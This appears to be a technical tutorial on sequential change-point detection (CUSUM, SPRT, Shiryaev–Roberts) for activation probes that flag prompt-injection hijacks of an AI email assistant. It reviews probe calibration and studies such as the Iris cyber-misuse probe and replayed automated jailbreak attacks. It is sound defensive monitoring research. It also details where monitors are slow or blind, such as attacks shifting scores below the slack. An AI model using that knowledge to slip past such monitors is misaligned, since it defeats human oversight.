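The sequential probability ratio test, which Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced, adds the evidence up. It assumes that one hypothesis holds for the entire stream: either all the readings come from f₀, or all of them come from f₁. After each reading the test updates the sum

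S_n = ℓ(x₁) + ℓ(x₂) + … + ℓ(x_n)

and does one of three things. It accepts "hijacked" if S_n has reached an upper boundary A, accepts "clean" if S_n has fallen to a lower boundary B, and otherwise takes another reading. Wald's approximations for the boundaries are

A = ln((1 − β)/α) and B = ln(β/(1 − α)),

where α is the chance of calling a clean stream hijacked and β the chance of calling a hijacked stream clean. Error rates of 1% and 5% put the boundaries at about 4.55 and −2.99.

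The sum falls to −1.6 over the three harmless readings, then climbs to 2.5 by the ninth reading. That is between the boundaries, so the test ends undecided. The six hijacked readings added 4.1 in total, but 1.6 of that only made up for the earlier fall.

A longer harmless start could make the SPRT miss the hijack entirely. If the scores 0.2, −0.4 and 0.1 had come twice before the hijack, the sum would have reached −3.2 at the sixth reading. The SPRT would have accepted "clean" and stopped one reading before the hijack began.

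Removing the lower boundary keeps the test running, but the sum still falls by 0.5 per harmless reading on average, so after 200 of them it would be near −100. If a hijack then began, the sum would take about 200 more readings just to return to zero. This delay arises because the SPRT gives every reading since the start the same weight, which is unsuitable for a stream that may change partway through.

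For the question the SPRT was designed to answer, though, Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low needs fewer readings on average, under either hypothesis. The result holds when the readings are independent and identically distributed under both hypotheses (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*).

In the example, a fixed-length test needs 16 readings to reach error rates of 1% and 5%, while the SPRT needs an average of about 6 for a clean stream and 8 for a hijacked one. These averages follow from Wald's identity, which states that the mean of the sum at stopping equals the mean number of readings times the mean of ℓ. In practice the averages are slightly higher, because the sum usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it.

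The SPRT is therefore the right test when the state can't change while the test runs. Suppose an alarm has paused the email assistant before a tool call. The model is either hijacked or not, and that won't change during the pause. A builder could ask the paused model a series of check questions, score its answers, and use an SPRT to decide after each one whether to ask another. An early verdict of "clean" lets the assistant resume the user's task sooner.

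### Page's CUSUM: evidence since the last reset

In 1954 E. S. Page proposed a cumulative sum that cannot build up the SPRT's debt. The CUSUM statistic starts at W₀ = 0 and follows

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + ℓ(x_n)),

with an alarm at the first n where W_n ≥ b. Whenever harmless readings would push the total below zero, it resets to zero.

| Reading | Score x | x − 0.5 | SPRT sum | CUSUM |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
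| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 4.1 |

With a threshold of 4, CUSUM raises the alarm at the ninth reading. Its statistic was last zero at the third reading, so it dates the change to the fourth, which is correct in this example.

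CUSUM always equals the SPRT sum minus the lowest value that sum has reached so far, counting its starting value of zero. At the ninth reading in the table, this is 2.5 − (−1.6) = 4.1. Equivalently, CUSUM tries every possible change-point, adds up the evidence from that reading to the present, and keeps the largest total.

*Change Detection Algorithms* describes how Page himself arrived at CUSUM by repeating the SPRT. The detector runs an SPRT, starts a new one each time the verdict is "clean", and raises an alarm the first time the verdict is "hijacked". Page suggested a lower boundary of zero on intuition, and later proofs confirmed it. In the example, the first three tests each end after one reading, and the fourth runs for six before reaching the threshold. CUSUM therefore uses all the readings since the last reset, and how many that is depends on the data. It only has to store their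 running total.

### Measuring false alarms and delay

A fair way to compare the rules is to give them the same ARL0 and then measure their detection delays. The ARL0 is E_∞[τ], the mean of the alarm time τ when no change ever occurs, and its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate per reading.

An ARL0 of 338 is an average, so a false alarm can come well before the 338th reading. Xie and colleagues note that the time to a false alarm is approximately exponential when the threshold is high, so false alarms arrive at a nearly constant rate. A harmless task of 50 readings would then have a false-alarm probability of about 1 − e^(−50/338), or 14%.

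In the worked stream the detection delay, τ − ν, is 9 − 4 = 5. Some authors also count the reading at ν itself, which gives 6, the number of hijacked readings the detector needed. The averages below use this second count.

For CUSUM on normal scores, an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives both quantities. If each step adds a normal amount with mean Δ and standard deviation 1, the mean number of readings to an alarm at threshold b is about

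(e^(−2Δc) + 2Δc − 1) / (2Δ²), where c = b + 1.166.

The 1.166 corrects for the total's overshoot of the threshold and of zero. In the example, setting Δ = −0.5 gives the ARL0, and Δ = +0.5 gives the mean delay. At the threshold of 4, the ARL0 is 338 readings and the mean delay is 8.3 readings. Shewhart's chart with the limit of 2.75 has almost the same ARL0, but its mean delay is 25 readings.

Shewhart's chart, however, is better than CUSUM at catching large shifts immediately. If a hijack moves the mean to 3, Shewhart's chart has a 60% chance of raising an alarm at the first hijacked reading, compared with only 7% for a CUSUM that is at zero and uses the settings above. An operator can run both rules on the same scores. Their combined false-alarm rate is at most roughly the sum of the two separate rates, so each limit has to be somewhat stricter than it would be alone.

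For any single rule, a lower threshold shortens the delay in detecting a change but causes more false alarms. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a shift of 0.1 standard deviations at reading 500, too small to notice in a plot. In their sample run, a CUSUM with a threshold of 2 raised the alarm 60 readings after the change. A threshold of 1 would have responded sooner, but it also produced a false alarm at reading 112.

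### Slack

In the example CUSUM subtracts 0.5 from every score before adding it. This amount is the slack, and practitioners often write the rule with the slack k explicit:

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + x_n − k).

When harmless and hijacked scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the log-likelihood ratio puts the slack k halfway between their means. A builder therefore chooses k by deciding how large a shift the detector should catch.

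The slack k keeps the total near zero only while harmless scores average less than k. Suppose a long, harmless table of prices raises the mean score from 0 to 0.5. The steps then average zero, so the total wanders instead of returning to zero, and Siegmund's formula gives an ARL0 of 27 readings instead of 338. A modest shift in harmless text can thus produce twelve times as many false alarms, even if no single reading looks odd.

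CUSUM is slow to detect an attack that moves the scores by less than the slack. If the attack raises the mean to only 0.25, the total still tends to fall back, and the alarm takes about 77 readings on average. A larger slack protects better against harmless drift, but it also widens the range of attacks that CUSUM detects slowly or only by chance. With a slack of 1, the original hijack would take 27 readings to detect at the same threshold, though false alarms would be far rarer.

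### Moving averages: a gradually fading past

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart, which S. W. Roberts introduced in 1959, neither drops the past nor resets. It updates

Z_n = λ x_n + (1 − λ) Z_{n−1}, with Z₀ = 0 and 0 < λ ≤ 1,

and raises an alarm when Z_n passes a limit. *Change Detection Algorithms* calls λ a forgetting factor and applies the same average to ℓ(x_n), so that the chart can detect other changes besides a shift in the mean. A reading that is j steps old has weight λ(1 − λ)^j. With λ = 0.2, a reading from ten steps ago counts about a tenth as much as the current one, and with λ = 1 the rule becomes Shewhart's chart.

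On the nine scores, with λ = 0.2, the EWMA is −0.02 after the third score and then rises to 0.25, 0.36, 0.60, 0.66, 0.81 and 0.87 over the six hijacked scores. It remains below their mean of 1.18 because its starting value and the three harmless scores still carry some weight.

This chart is practical because it runs on raw scores, without any model of how a hijack changes them. Its weakness is inertia. A run of very low harmless scores pulls the average below its normal level, and if a hijack starts then, the average must first climb back, which delays detection. The same low scores wouldn't delay CUSUM, because its statistic can't fall below zero.

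### Shiryaev's rules: every possible starting point

CUSUM dates the change to the single most likely reading. Albert Shiryaev's approach, from the early 1960s, accounts for all possible starting points together. It needs a prior, which gives each possible change-point a probability before any data arrive. Karunamuni and Zhang explain in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution* that Shiryaev assumed a geometric prior: at each reading, if the change hasn't yet happened, it happens with a fixed probability ρ. Under this assumption, the optimal rule raises an alarm once p_n, the probability that the change has already happened, exceeds a fixed level.

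The update takes two steps. First allow for a change at the new reading,

q = p_{n−1} + (1 − p_{n−1}) ρ,

and then apply Bayes' rule with the likelihood ratio L = e^ℓ(x_n),

p_n = qL / (qL + 1 − q).

With ρ = 0.01, the probability that the stream has changed is 1% after the third reading, 21% after the sixth, 52% after the eighth and 67% after the ninth. An operator who wanted 95% certainty would not yet have raised an alarm.

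Unlike the CUSUM total, the result has a direct meaning, but it depends on ρ. An operator seldom knows how often planted text arrives, and an attacker can change that frequency. The geometric prior also implies that a change will eventually happen, whereas most email tasks end without one.

The Shiryaev–Roberts rule removes the prior by letting ρ shrink to zero. Its statistic starts at R₀ = 0 and follows

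R_n = (1 + R_{n−1}) · e^ℓ(x_n),

with an alarm at R_n ≥ B. Written out, R_n is the sum, over every possible change-point up to now, of the likelihood ratio for a change there. CUSUM takes the largest term (and its logarithm), while Shiryaev–Roberts adds all the terms. The "1 +" admits one new possible starting point at each reading.

On the nine scores, R takes the values 0.7, 0.7, 1.1, 4.8, 7.8, 26, 41, 103 and 190. A change at the fourth reading contributes 60 of the final 190, one at the third contributes 40, and one at the fifth contributes 27. If all nine starting points were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the change began at the fourth reading would be only 32%. CUSUM's best guess at when the change began is therefore quite uncertain, and anyone using it to find the planted sentence should also search the neighbouring readings.

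A threshold of B guarantees an ARL0 of at least B. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) shows this using the fact that, without a change, R_n − n has an average of zero at every n. A threshold of 100 would have raised the alarm at the eighth reading, though with a lower ARL0 than the CUSUM above.

### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Page designed CUSUM to be simple and useful, without a proof that it was the best rule. To ask whether any rule is best, one has to say which delay should be short, because the delay depends on when the change happens and on the state of the detector at that moment. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, took the worst case of both. For each change-point ν and each possible history before it, compute the mean delay,

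E_ν[ max(0, τ − ν + 1) | x₁, …, x_{ν−1} ],

and then take the largest value over all change-points and all histories. The best rule has the smallest worst case among all rules whose ARL0 is at least some required value γ.

Lorden proved that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal by this standard, meaning that the ratio of its worst-case delay to the smallest possible one approaches 1 as γ goes to infinity. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal for any γ. His result is for a version that waits until the next reading arrives to reset a negative total W_n to zero. Veeravalli and Banerjee point out that the two versions cross any positive threshold at the same reading, so in practice they are the same detector.

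The theorems have strict assumptions:

- Before the change, the readings are independent draws from one known distribution, f₀.
- From the change-point onward, they are independent draws from another known distribution, f₁.
- The change happens once and lasts until the alarm.

Each assumption is doubtful for a hijacked model. Readings from neighbouring tokens are dependent, the attacker can influence f₁, and in AgentDrift's partial hijacks the agent returns to the user's task after a step or two. Xie suggests that for language models the change is better defined as a change in the distribution of each score given the past, and that the stream may keep changing after an attack begins. The theorems are therefore a good reason to use CUSUM to combine scores that roughly fit the assumptions, but they cannot guarantee its performance on a real agent.

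The second assumption is the easiest to relax. If the size of the shift is unknown, the detector can compute a CUSUM for many possible sizes and use the largest value, a method called the generalised likelihood ratio. Lorden showed that, for a common family of distributions, this does as well in the limit as a CUSUM that knows the size in advance. It takes more computation, because a single running total is generally not enough. The detector has to keep past readings, or at least a window of them, and search them again at every step.

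Lorden's worst case has a natural interpretation in security, although it may look too pessimistic. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe later work by Moustakides on an adversary who chooses when the change happens. The delay to minimise is Lorden's if the adversary can see the readings, and otherwise a milder measure by Moshe Pollak, which averages over the histories that haven't yet caused an alarm and takes the worst case over change-points only. Someone who plants text in an email usually can't see the assistant's activations, so Pollak's measure fits that case better. In both versions the adversary chooses only the timing, whereas a real attacker also chooses the words.

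The two measures are equal for CUSUM. Its total never falls below zero, so the worst time for a change is when the total is zero, as it is at the start. Under the assumptions above, a builder can therefore estimate CUSUM's worst-case delay by simulating streams that are hijacked from the first reading.

Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* (1985) used this milder measure to derive an almost optimal rule from the Shiryaev–Roberts family. The ordinary Shiryaev–Roberts rule is exactly optimal in a different setting, where the change comes in the distant future, after the detector has raised many false alarms and restarted after each one (*On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, 2007). *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (2009) traces this result to Shiryaev's work in the early 1960s on a continuous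 version of the problem.

The choice between CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts thus depends partly on when changes tend to occur. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) cites an analysis by Pollak and Siegmund, for low false-alarm rates, in which CUSUM was faster at detecting changes at the very beginning and Shiryaev–Roberts was faster at detecting changes long after the start. A detector that restarts with every email task is closer to the first case, while one that monitors a long-running agent for weeks is closer to the second.

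### How short the delay can be

After a change, the CUSUM total rises by D per reading on average. A threshold of b = ln(γ) guarantees an ARL0 of at least γ, so the delay should be roughly

ln(ARL0) / D.

Lorden proved that no rule can improve on this rate when the ARL0 is very large. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL0, making false alarms much rarer adds fairly little delay. In the example, where D = 0.5, multiplying the ARL0 by ten adds ln(10)/0.5, or about 4.6 readings, to the delay.

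At practical thresholds, CUSUM's mean delay can be shorter than the rate formula gives, so the formula is not a strict minimum. At a threshold of 5, Siegmund's approximation gives an ARL0 of about 940 and a mean delay of 10.3 readings, about a quarter less than the rate formula's ln(940)/0.5 = 13.7.

| CUSUM threshold | ARL0 | Mean delay | ln(ARL0)/D |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 338 | 8.3 | 11.6 |
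| 5 | 938 | 10.3 | 13.7 |
| 8 | 19,100 | 16.3 | 19.7 |
| 12 | 1,040,000 | 24.3 | 27.7 |

The gap between the last two columns stays near 3.4 readings in every row. It shrinks as a share of the delay, so the ratio of the two columns approaches 1, which is all the theorem guarantees. But even with one false alarm in a million readings, the formula overestimates the delay by 14%.

Most of the gap arises because the guarantee ARL0 ≥ e^b is very conservative. At a threshold of 5, the guaranteed minimum is only 148 readings, while the actual ARL0 is over six times that. A builder who wanted an ARL0 of 940 and set the threshold to ln(940) = 6.84 would get an ARL0 of about 6,000 and a delay of 14 readings.

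Simulations of Shiryaev's rule show a similar discrepancy. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated the same change from N(0, 1) to N(1, 1), with ρ = 0.01, and compared the delays with an asymptotic formula that already includes correction terms. When the chance of a false alarm before the change was 12%, the formula gave a delay of 10.3 readings and the simulation gave 6.9. When the chance was about 6 in a million, the formula gave 30.2 and the simulation gave 27.6.

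An error of three readings in the estimated delay matters a great deal for an agent that might make the harmful call after two, though it would hardly matter in a factory that takes thousands. Builders should therefore find the delay by simulation and use the formula only to see what the delay depends on.

The detection delay depends mostly on D, which grows with the square of the shift for normally distributed scores. If a better probe moved the hijacked mean from 1 to 2, D would rise from 0.5 to 2. With the slack and threshold adjusted to keep the ARL0 near 940, the delay would fall from 10.3 readings to about 3.3 by Siegmund's approximation. Lowering the threshold on the original scores could give the same delay, but it would cause a false alarm about every 19 readings.

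## Turning activations into a score worth adding up

The sequential tests take one number per reading, but an activation holds thousands. Modeling the activations directly, by fitting one probability density, f₀, to harmless readings and another, f₁, to hijacked ones, is hard. Even a normal distribution over vectors of 5,120 numbers has about 13 million variances and covariances to estimate, and activations may not be normally distributed.

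The tests need only the ratio of the two densities. For an activation h, the ideal score is

ℓ(h) = ln( f₁(h) / f₀(h) ),

the log-likelihood ratio of the whole vector. Two activations with the same ratio are equally strong evidence of a hijack, however different they are otherwise, so reducing h to ℓ(h) loses nothing that bears on the question. For a single reading, the Neyman–Pearson lemma makes this precise: among all tests with a given false-positive rate, a threshold on the likelihood ratio catches the most attacks.

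*Stacked Residuals of Dynamic Layers for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2022) starts from the same lemma, approximates the ratio directly from data and feeds the result to a cumulative sum. Moustakides and Basioti (2019), in *Training Neural Networks for Likelihood/Density Ratio Estimation*, work out which training objectives make a neural network converge to the ratio or a function of it. One of them is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training a probe.

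### What a probe's logit contains

Suppose that a share π of the training readings are hijacked, and that the probe gives activation h a probability p of being one of them. The average cross-entropy loss at h is proportional to

−π f₁(h) ln p − (1 − π) f₀(h) ln(1 − p).

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives the best possible answer,

p = π f₁(h) / ( π f₁(h) + (1 − π) f₀(h) ),

which is Bayes' rule for a population with the same share of hijacks as the training set. Dividing p by 1 − p and taking logarithms then gives

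ln( p / (1 − p) ) = ℓ(h) + ln( π / (1 − π) ).

The left side is the probe's logit, which for a linear probe is w·h + b. A well-calibrated probe's logit is therefore the log-likelihood ratio plus a constant, the log prior odds of its training set. This constant is zero if half the training readings come from a hijacked model, and ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, if 10% do.

A classifier that decides once can correct for this constant by moving its threshold, but CUSUM adds the constant at every reading. In the nine-score example, ℓ averages +0.5 after the hijack, so the uncorrected logits would average −1.7. Even the highest score, 1.6, would contribute −1.1, so the CUSUM total would stay at zero. In general, only about one hijacked reading in 22 would raise the total, and the next would usually lower it again. If 90% of the training readings were hijacked, the constant would instead be +2.2, and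 a harmless stream would reach the threshold of 4 after about three readings.

The remedy is to subtract ln(π/(1 − π)) from every logit, which for a linear probe changes only b. Forensic scientists make the same correction because they want to report the strength of the evidence separately from how common guilt was in their training data. For example, *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (2025) divides the odds from a calibrated classifier by the ratio of the two classes in the training set. Weighting the two classes equally in the loss also works, because the weights then determine the priors, as *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains. Here π is the hijacked share of whatever units enter the loss. If 10% of the training emails contain an attack but the probe trains on tokens, and hijacked stretches make up 1% of the tokens, then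 π is 0.01 and the constant to subtract is −4.6.

The identity also requires calibration, which a probe with thousands of weights and a few thousand examples often lacks. Such a probe can separate its training data perfectly, which makes its logits far too large. The usual fix is to score examples that the probe didn't train on and use logistic regression to fit a line, α + βs, where s is the score. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) uses this method and notes that the result is a log-likelihood ratio only under equal class priors.

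A builder can then check whether the scores are calibrated. A score is calibrated if its log-likelihood ratio equals the score itself, a definition that *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) takes from van Leeuwen and Brümmer. For instance, scores near 2 should be e² ≈ 7.4 times as common among hijacked readings as among harmless ones.

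### What an imperfect score costs in delay

A sequential test can't make up for a score that measures the wrong thing. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) shows this for models that get stuck repeating themselves. On synthetic streams, a sequential monitor based on token log-probabilities raised alarms on 63% of healthy streams and caught 42% of the loops in which the model was confident. The monitor compares each token's log-probability with the model's uncertainty, so a confident token looks normal even in a loop.

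Most probes lie somewhere between useless and ideal. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, derives how much delay an imperfect score costs. Let Y = s(h) − k be the amount that CUSUM adds at a reading, where s is any score and k the slack. Y must average less than zero before the change and more than zero after it. Performance then depends on two quantities:

- E₁[Y], the mean step after the change. The total climbs at this rate, so reaching a threshold b takes about b / E₁[Y] readings.
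- ω, the positive number for which E₀[e^(ωY)] = 1, where E₀ is the average before the change. It governs how quickly false alarms become rare as the threshold rises, since the ARL0 grows like e^(ωb).

Eliminating b gives

delay ≈ ln(ARL0) / I(s), where I(s) = ω · E₁[Y].

Itkin calls I(s) the realised information rate, and proves that

I(s) ≤ D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the readings after and before the change. In words, no score can yield more usable evidence per reading than the readings contain, and a score that yields a quarter of it takes about four times as long to raise the alarm. The proof applies a known inequality, the Donsker–Varadhan formula, according to which E₁[g] − ln E₀[e^g] ≤ D for any function g of the reading. Choosing g = ωY makes the second term zero and leaves the theorem.

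The two sides are equal only if Y is a positive multiple of the log-likelihood ratio. Itkin's condition is that s is a stretched or shifted version of that ratio, but the slack must also cancel the shift. In the normal example, when the slack is 0.5, the raw score x has a rate of 0.5, which equals D. When the slack is 0.25, the rate falls to 0.375 and the delay for a given ARL0 grows by about a third. A constant of −2.2 that the slack doesn't cancel makes the mean step after the change negative, so the theorem no longer applies.

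Multiplying a score by a positive constant doesn't change the rate. If an overconfident probe's logits are all twice as large as they should be, its mean step doubles and its ω halves. Once the slack and threshold are doubled too, it raises exactly the same alarms. This kind of overconfidence therefore doesn't slow detection, though it makes a threshold calculated from theory wrong. Itkin sets the slack halfway between the model's mean logits for the two classes, which cancels any constant offset from the training set.

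If harmless scores are roughly normal, the rate with this slack is simply

I(s) = 2m² / σ₀²,

where m is half the gap between the two means and σ₀ is the standard deviation of harmless scores. A builder can estimate both from validation data and compare two candidate probes before running a single stream.

### Hallucination onset: most of the speed comes from the score

Itkin tested the theory on hallucination, meaning text that a model makes up, rather than on hijacking. The detectors read 33 features per token, taken from the text, the generating model's log-probabilities and a second model's judgement of whether the source supports the text. None of the features came from activations. The data were 2,700 answers from the RAGTruth collection, in which people had marked the hallucinated passages, and the change-point was the first marked token. Itkin set every detector's threshold to give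 about the same ARL0 and then measured the delay. At an ARL0 of 100 tokens, the results were:

| Detector | Mean delay for onsets it caught (tokens) | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---:|---:|
| CUSUM on fitted normal densities | about 41 | not reported |
| Linear score per token | 30.8 | 31% |
| Nonlinear score per token | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network, threshold on its output | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

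The normal-density CUSUM was the slowest, even though it used the right accumulation rule. It treated the 33 features as independent and normally distributed, so it accumulated the wrong log-likelihood ratio. This approach would probably do even worse on an activation, which contains thousands of numbers.

The recurrent CUSUM's detection delay was 19.3 tokens shorter than the linear score's. Replacing the linear score with a nonlinear one that still looked at one token at a time saved 12.9 of those tokens. Adding CUSUM to the nonlinear score saved another 4.5, bringing the delay to 13.4 tokens. The recurrent network's use of earlier context saved the last 1.9, which is within the noise. Retraining with five random seeds confirmed the gain from CUSUM, but the gain from context was indistinguishable from zero. This is a reason for a builder with limited time to improve the single-token score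 before designing an elaborate memory.

These delays describe only the onsets that each detector caught, and most detectors caught about 30%. When Itkin counted the full remaining length of the answer as the delay for each missed onset, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens. The limit on false alarms was also very loose. The answers are about 120 tokens long, so at an ARL0 of 100 roughly 70% of clean answers would set off an alarm.

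Recall is probably low partly because Itkin counts an alarm before the onset as a miss, and such alarms are frequent when the threshold is this low. This would explain why the recurrent CUSUM's recall rose from 19% to 24% and then 32% as the ARL0 rose from 50 to 100 and 200, even though a stricter threshold normally lowers recall. The linear score's recall fell as usual, from 35% to 20%, so early alarms can't account for all of the misses.

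The theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens, based on an estimated D of 3.5 units of evidence per token. The recurrent network's score provided 0.78 units per token, less than a quarter of D. The rate formula gives a delay of 5.9 tokens for that score, but the actual delay was 11.5, because the formula assumes independence and neighbouring scores were strongly correlated. The theoretical minimum is optimistic for the same reason, as Itkin acknowledges.

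Itkin tried several ways of closing the gap. Reshaping the finished scores raised the rate by 12%. Adding features that compared the answer with five alternative answers had no measurable effect. Penalising the variance of harmless scores during training didn't help measurably either, because the difference between the means shrank in proportion. Itkin concludes that a detector needs features that separate the two states more sharply, and names probes of a model's internal state as one source.

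### The Iris Cyber Probe

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the Iris Cyber Probe, which combines activations with memory. The probe monitors Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI, at every token. It detects misuse by users, such as a request to wipe someone else's database, and harmful help from the model in response. It doesn't detect hijacking, so we can learn little about the email assistant from its accuracy figures, but the study is a large, direct comparison of probes with and without memory.

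At each token, the probe does the following:

1. It takes the residual-stream vector of 5,120 numbers that enters layer 26.
2. It normalises the vector, multiplies it by a learned matrix and applies a nonlinear function, which leaves 64 features.
3. It updates a memory of 128 numbers with a minGRU, a simple recurrent network.
4. It takes a weighted sum of the memory, adds a constant to get a logit and converts the logit to a probability.

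The whole probe has about 350,000 parameters. A minGRU updates each number m in its memory by

m_t = (1 − z_t) m_{t−1} + z_t c_t,

where the new value c_t and the gate z_t, which lies between 0 and 1, both depend on the current token's features. This is the EWMA update with a forgetting factor that changes from token to token. A neutral token can leave the memory almost as it was, while a decisive one can overwrite it.

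Alfano and colleagues trained the probe on about a million labelled chunks from 52,387 conversations, half of them longer than 18,000 tokens. A language model split each conversation into chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation. It then answered a fixed series of policy questions to label each chunk, but left the chunk unlabelled if the possible answers led to different verdicts.

Training a probe on labels this fine helps it locate the harm. With the same architecture and training settings, probes trained on chunk labels scored 0.896 at ranking requests and 0.860 at ranking the model's own actions, while probes trained on one label per conversation scored 0.654 and 0.624. (The scores summarise performance at false-positive rates up to 10%, and guessing scores 0.5.) Conversation labels did slightly better at detecting whether a conversation contained any harm, 0.960 against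 0.943. A detector that has to act between an email and a tool call must locate the harm, so its builder should label steps or chunks.

The training loss gives most weight to the highest-scoring tokens in a chunk, which suits a detector that raises the alarm as soon as any token crosses a threshold. But the resulting logits are not log-likelihood ratios for single tokens, even though the loss weights harmful and harmless chunks equally. They would need recalibrating before being added up.

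For the main comparison, Alfano and colleagues set each detector's thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. On the test conversations they obtained:

| Monitor | Memory | Harmful chunks caught | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Iris (minGRU) | Yes | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Attention over all earlier tokens | Yes | 95.5% | 16.0% | 94.8% | 5.7% |
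| Attention with a fixed query | Yes | 88.4% | 16.7% | 93.0% | 6.0% |
| Nonlinear probe on one token | No | 83.3% | 8.7% | 92.7% | 5.3% |
| Kimi K3 reading the text | Reads earlier text | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |

Memory helped mainly to locate the harm within a conversation. The stateless probe, which uses only the current token's activation, found nearly as many harmful conversations as Iris but missed more of the harmful chunks within them. A probe that retains nothing from the request can score a later step in an attack as harmless, although the language model's attention already brings some of that context into each activation. The kind of memory also mattered, since attention with a fixed query ranked chunks worse than the stateless probe did.

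None of the stateless probes used CUSUM, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap simple accumulation would have closed. Alfano and colleagues did try averaging the stateless probe's logits over four tokens, but the probe did better on the validation data without averaging.

Iris's margin over the text monitor Kimi K3, 93.1% against 72.7%, should be interpreted cautiously. Iris also flagged more of the harmless chunks, and the two monitors were almost level on whole conversations. Iris had trained on a million labels produced by the same procedure as the test labels, whereas Kimi K3 received the policy in a prompt and made one judgement per chunk. On a separate set of isolated cybersecurity requests, Kimi K3 and two other text monitors were slightly better than Iris at low false-positive rates. The result shows that a small specialised probe can beat a large general model at the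 task the probe was trained for, using a tiny fraction of the computation.

A sequential detector is meant to detect a change soon after it happens, and Iris did this well, though not always immediately. Its first alert came within the first harmful chunk in 56% of the harmful test conversations, later in 28%, and before the first chunk labelled harmful in 10%. In the other 6%, it never raised an alert.

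Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks by Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that adapts its attempts to the target's responses. Shade had succeeded against Beam in 1,282 of 15,507 attempts, or 8.27%. Iris flagged 1,171 of the successes before Beam began its answer and another 24 during the answer, which would have cut the success rate to 0.56%. For 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, at least one successful attack still went unflagged. Shade never received Iris's verdicts, so the replay doesn't measure what an attacker could achieve by adapting to the probe.

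### Adding a question before taking the reading

Changing the activation can also improve the score. In prompted probing, the operator adds an instruction after the text, such as a question about whether it contains violence, and the probe reads the activation where the model would begin its answer. TaskTracker's template similarly asks the model to list the requests it has received. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) tested prompted probing on a version of GPT-4o and found it more accurate than probing without a prompt, especially with few training examples or with test data unlike the training data.

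The added text needn't affect the agent's work. A language model keeps intermediate results for the tokens it has read in its KV cache. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), David, Fomin and LeVi run the model on about 30 extra tokens, starting from that cache, and take the reading at the end. They then restore the cache to its earlier state, so the model continues as if the extra text had never been there.

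Even a generic suffix made the probe's reading steadier. David and colleagues found that a typo rotated the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees, and that about three typos per message lowered a prompt-injection probe's recall by 12 percentage points at a 1% false-positive rate. The disturbance faded within about ten tokens, so reading the activation at the end of the suffix avoided most of it and restored nearly all of the lost recall. A steadier reading should give CUSUM a smaller σ₀ and therefore a faster alarm, though David and colleagues measured single decisions rather than streams.

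In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) compared suffixes of similar length to find out what a suffix should contain. They used three open-weight models and tested each probe on attack collections not in its training data. One suffix stated a fact about the ocean, one asked the model to read the message carefully, one asked it to classify the input as malicious or benign, and one asked it to classify the input as A or B without explaining the letters.

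On Llama-3.1-8B, the ocean fact and the request for attention left the average AUROC almost unchanged, while both classification suffixes raised it by nearly 0.04. The probe ranked attacks about as well with the meaningless labels as with the real ones. On Gemma-4-12B, both classification suffixes raised the average by about 0.03, but the ocean fact also raised it by 0.013. On Qwen3.5-9B, where the probe was already strong, the gains were around 0.01.

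The real labels mattered much more at a false-positive rate of 1%. Asking about malice raised Llama's average recall from 31% to 51%, whereas the labels A and B lowered it to about 23%. The real labels raised Gemma's recall from 18% to 42%. An operator who can tolerate few false alarms should therefore name the actual categories and compare suffixes at the intended false-positive rate, because AUROC obscures this difference.

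All of these tests used chat-style messages, and David and Fomin leave tool calls and long agent runs for later work. For the email assistant, the natural adaptation would be to ask, after each tool output, whether the text contains instructions that didn't come from the user. Adding thirty tokens after each tool output is acceptable, but adding them after every token would be far too many. The suffix also changes the distribution of the scores, so a builder who adds one has to retrain the probe and then reset the slack and threshold.

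### When to choose CUSUM and when a recurrent probe

A linear probe with CUSUM suits cases with few labelled hijacks and only a handful of readings per task, such as one after each tool output. Besides the probe, it has only two settings, the slack and the threshold, and an operator can change either without retraining. If a nonlinear probe separates single readings better on new attacks, it can replace the linear one without other changes to the detector. In Itkin's study, the difference in performance between a nonlinear probe with CUSUM and the recurrent network was within noise.

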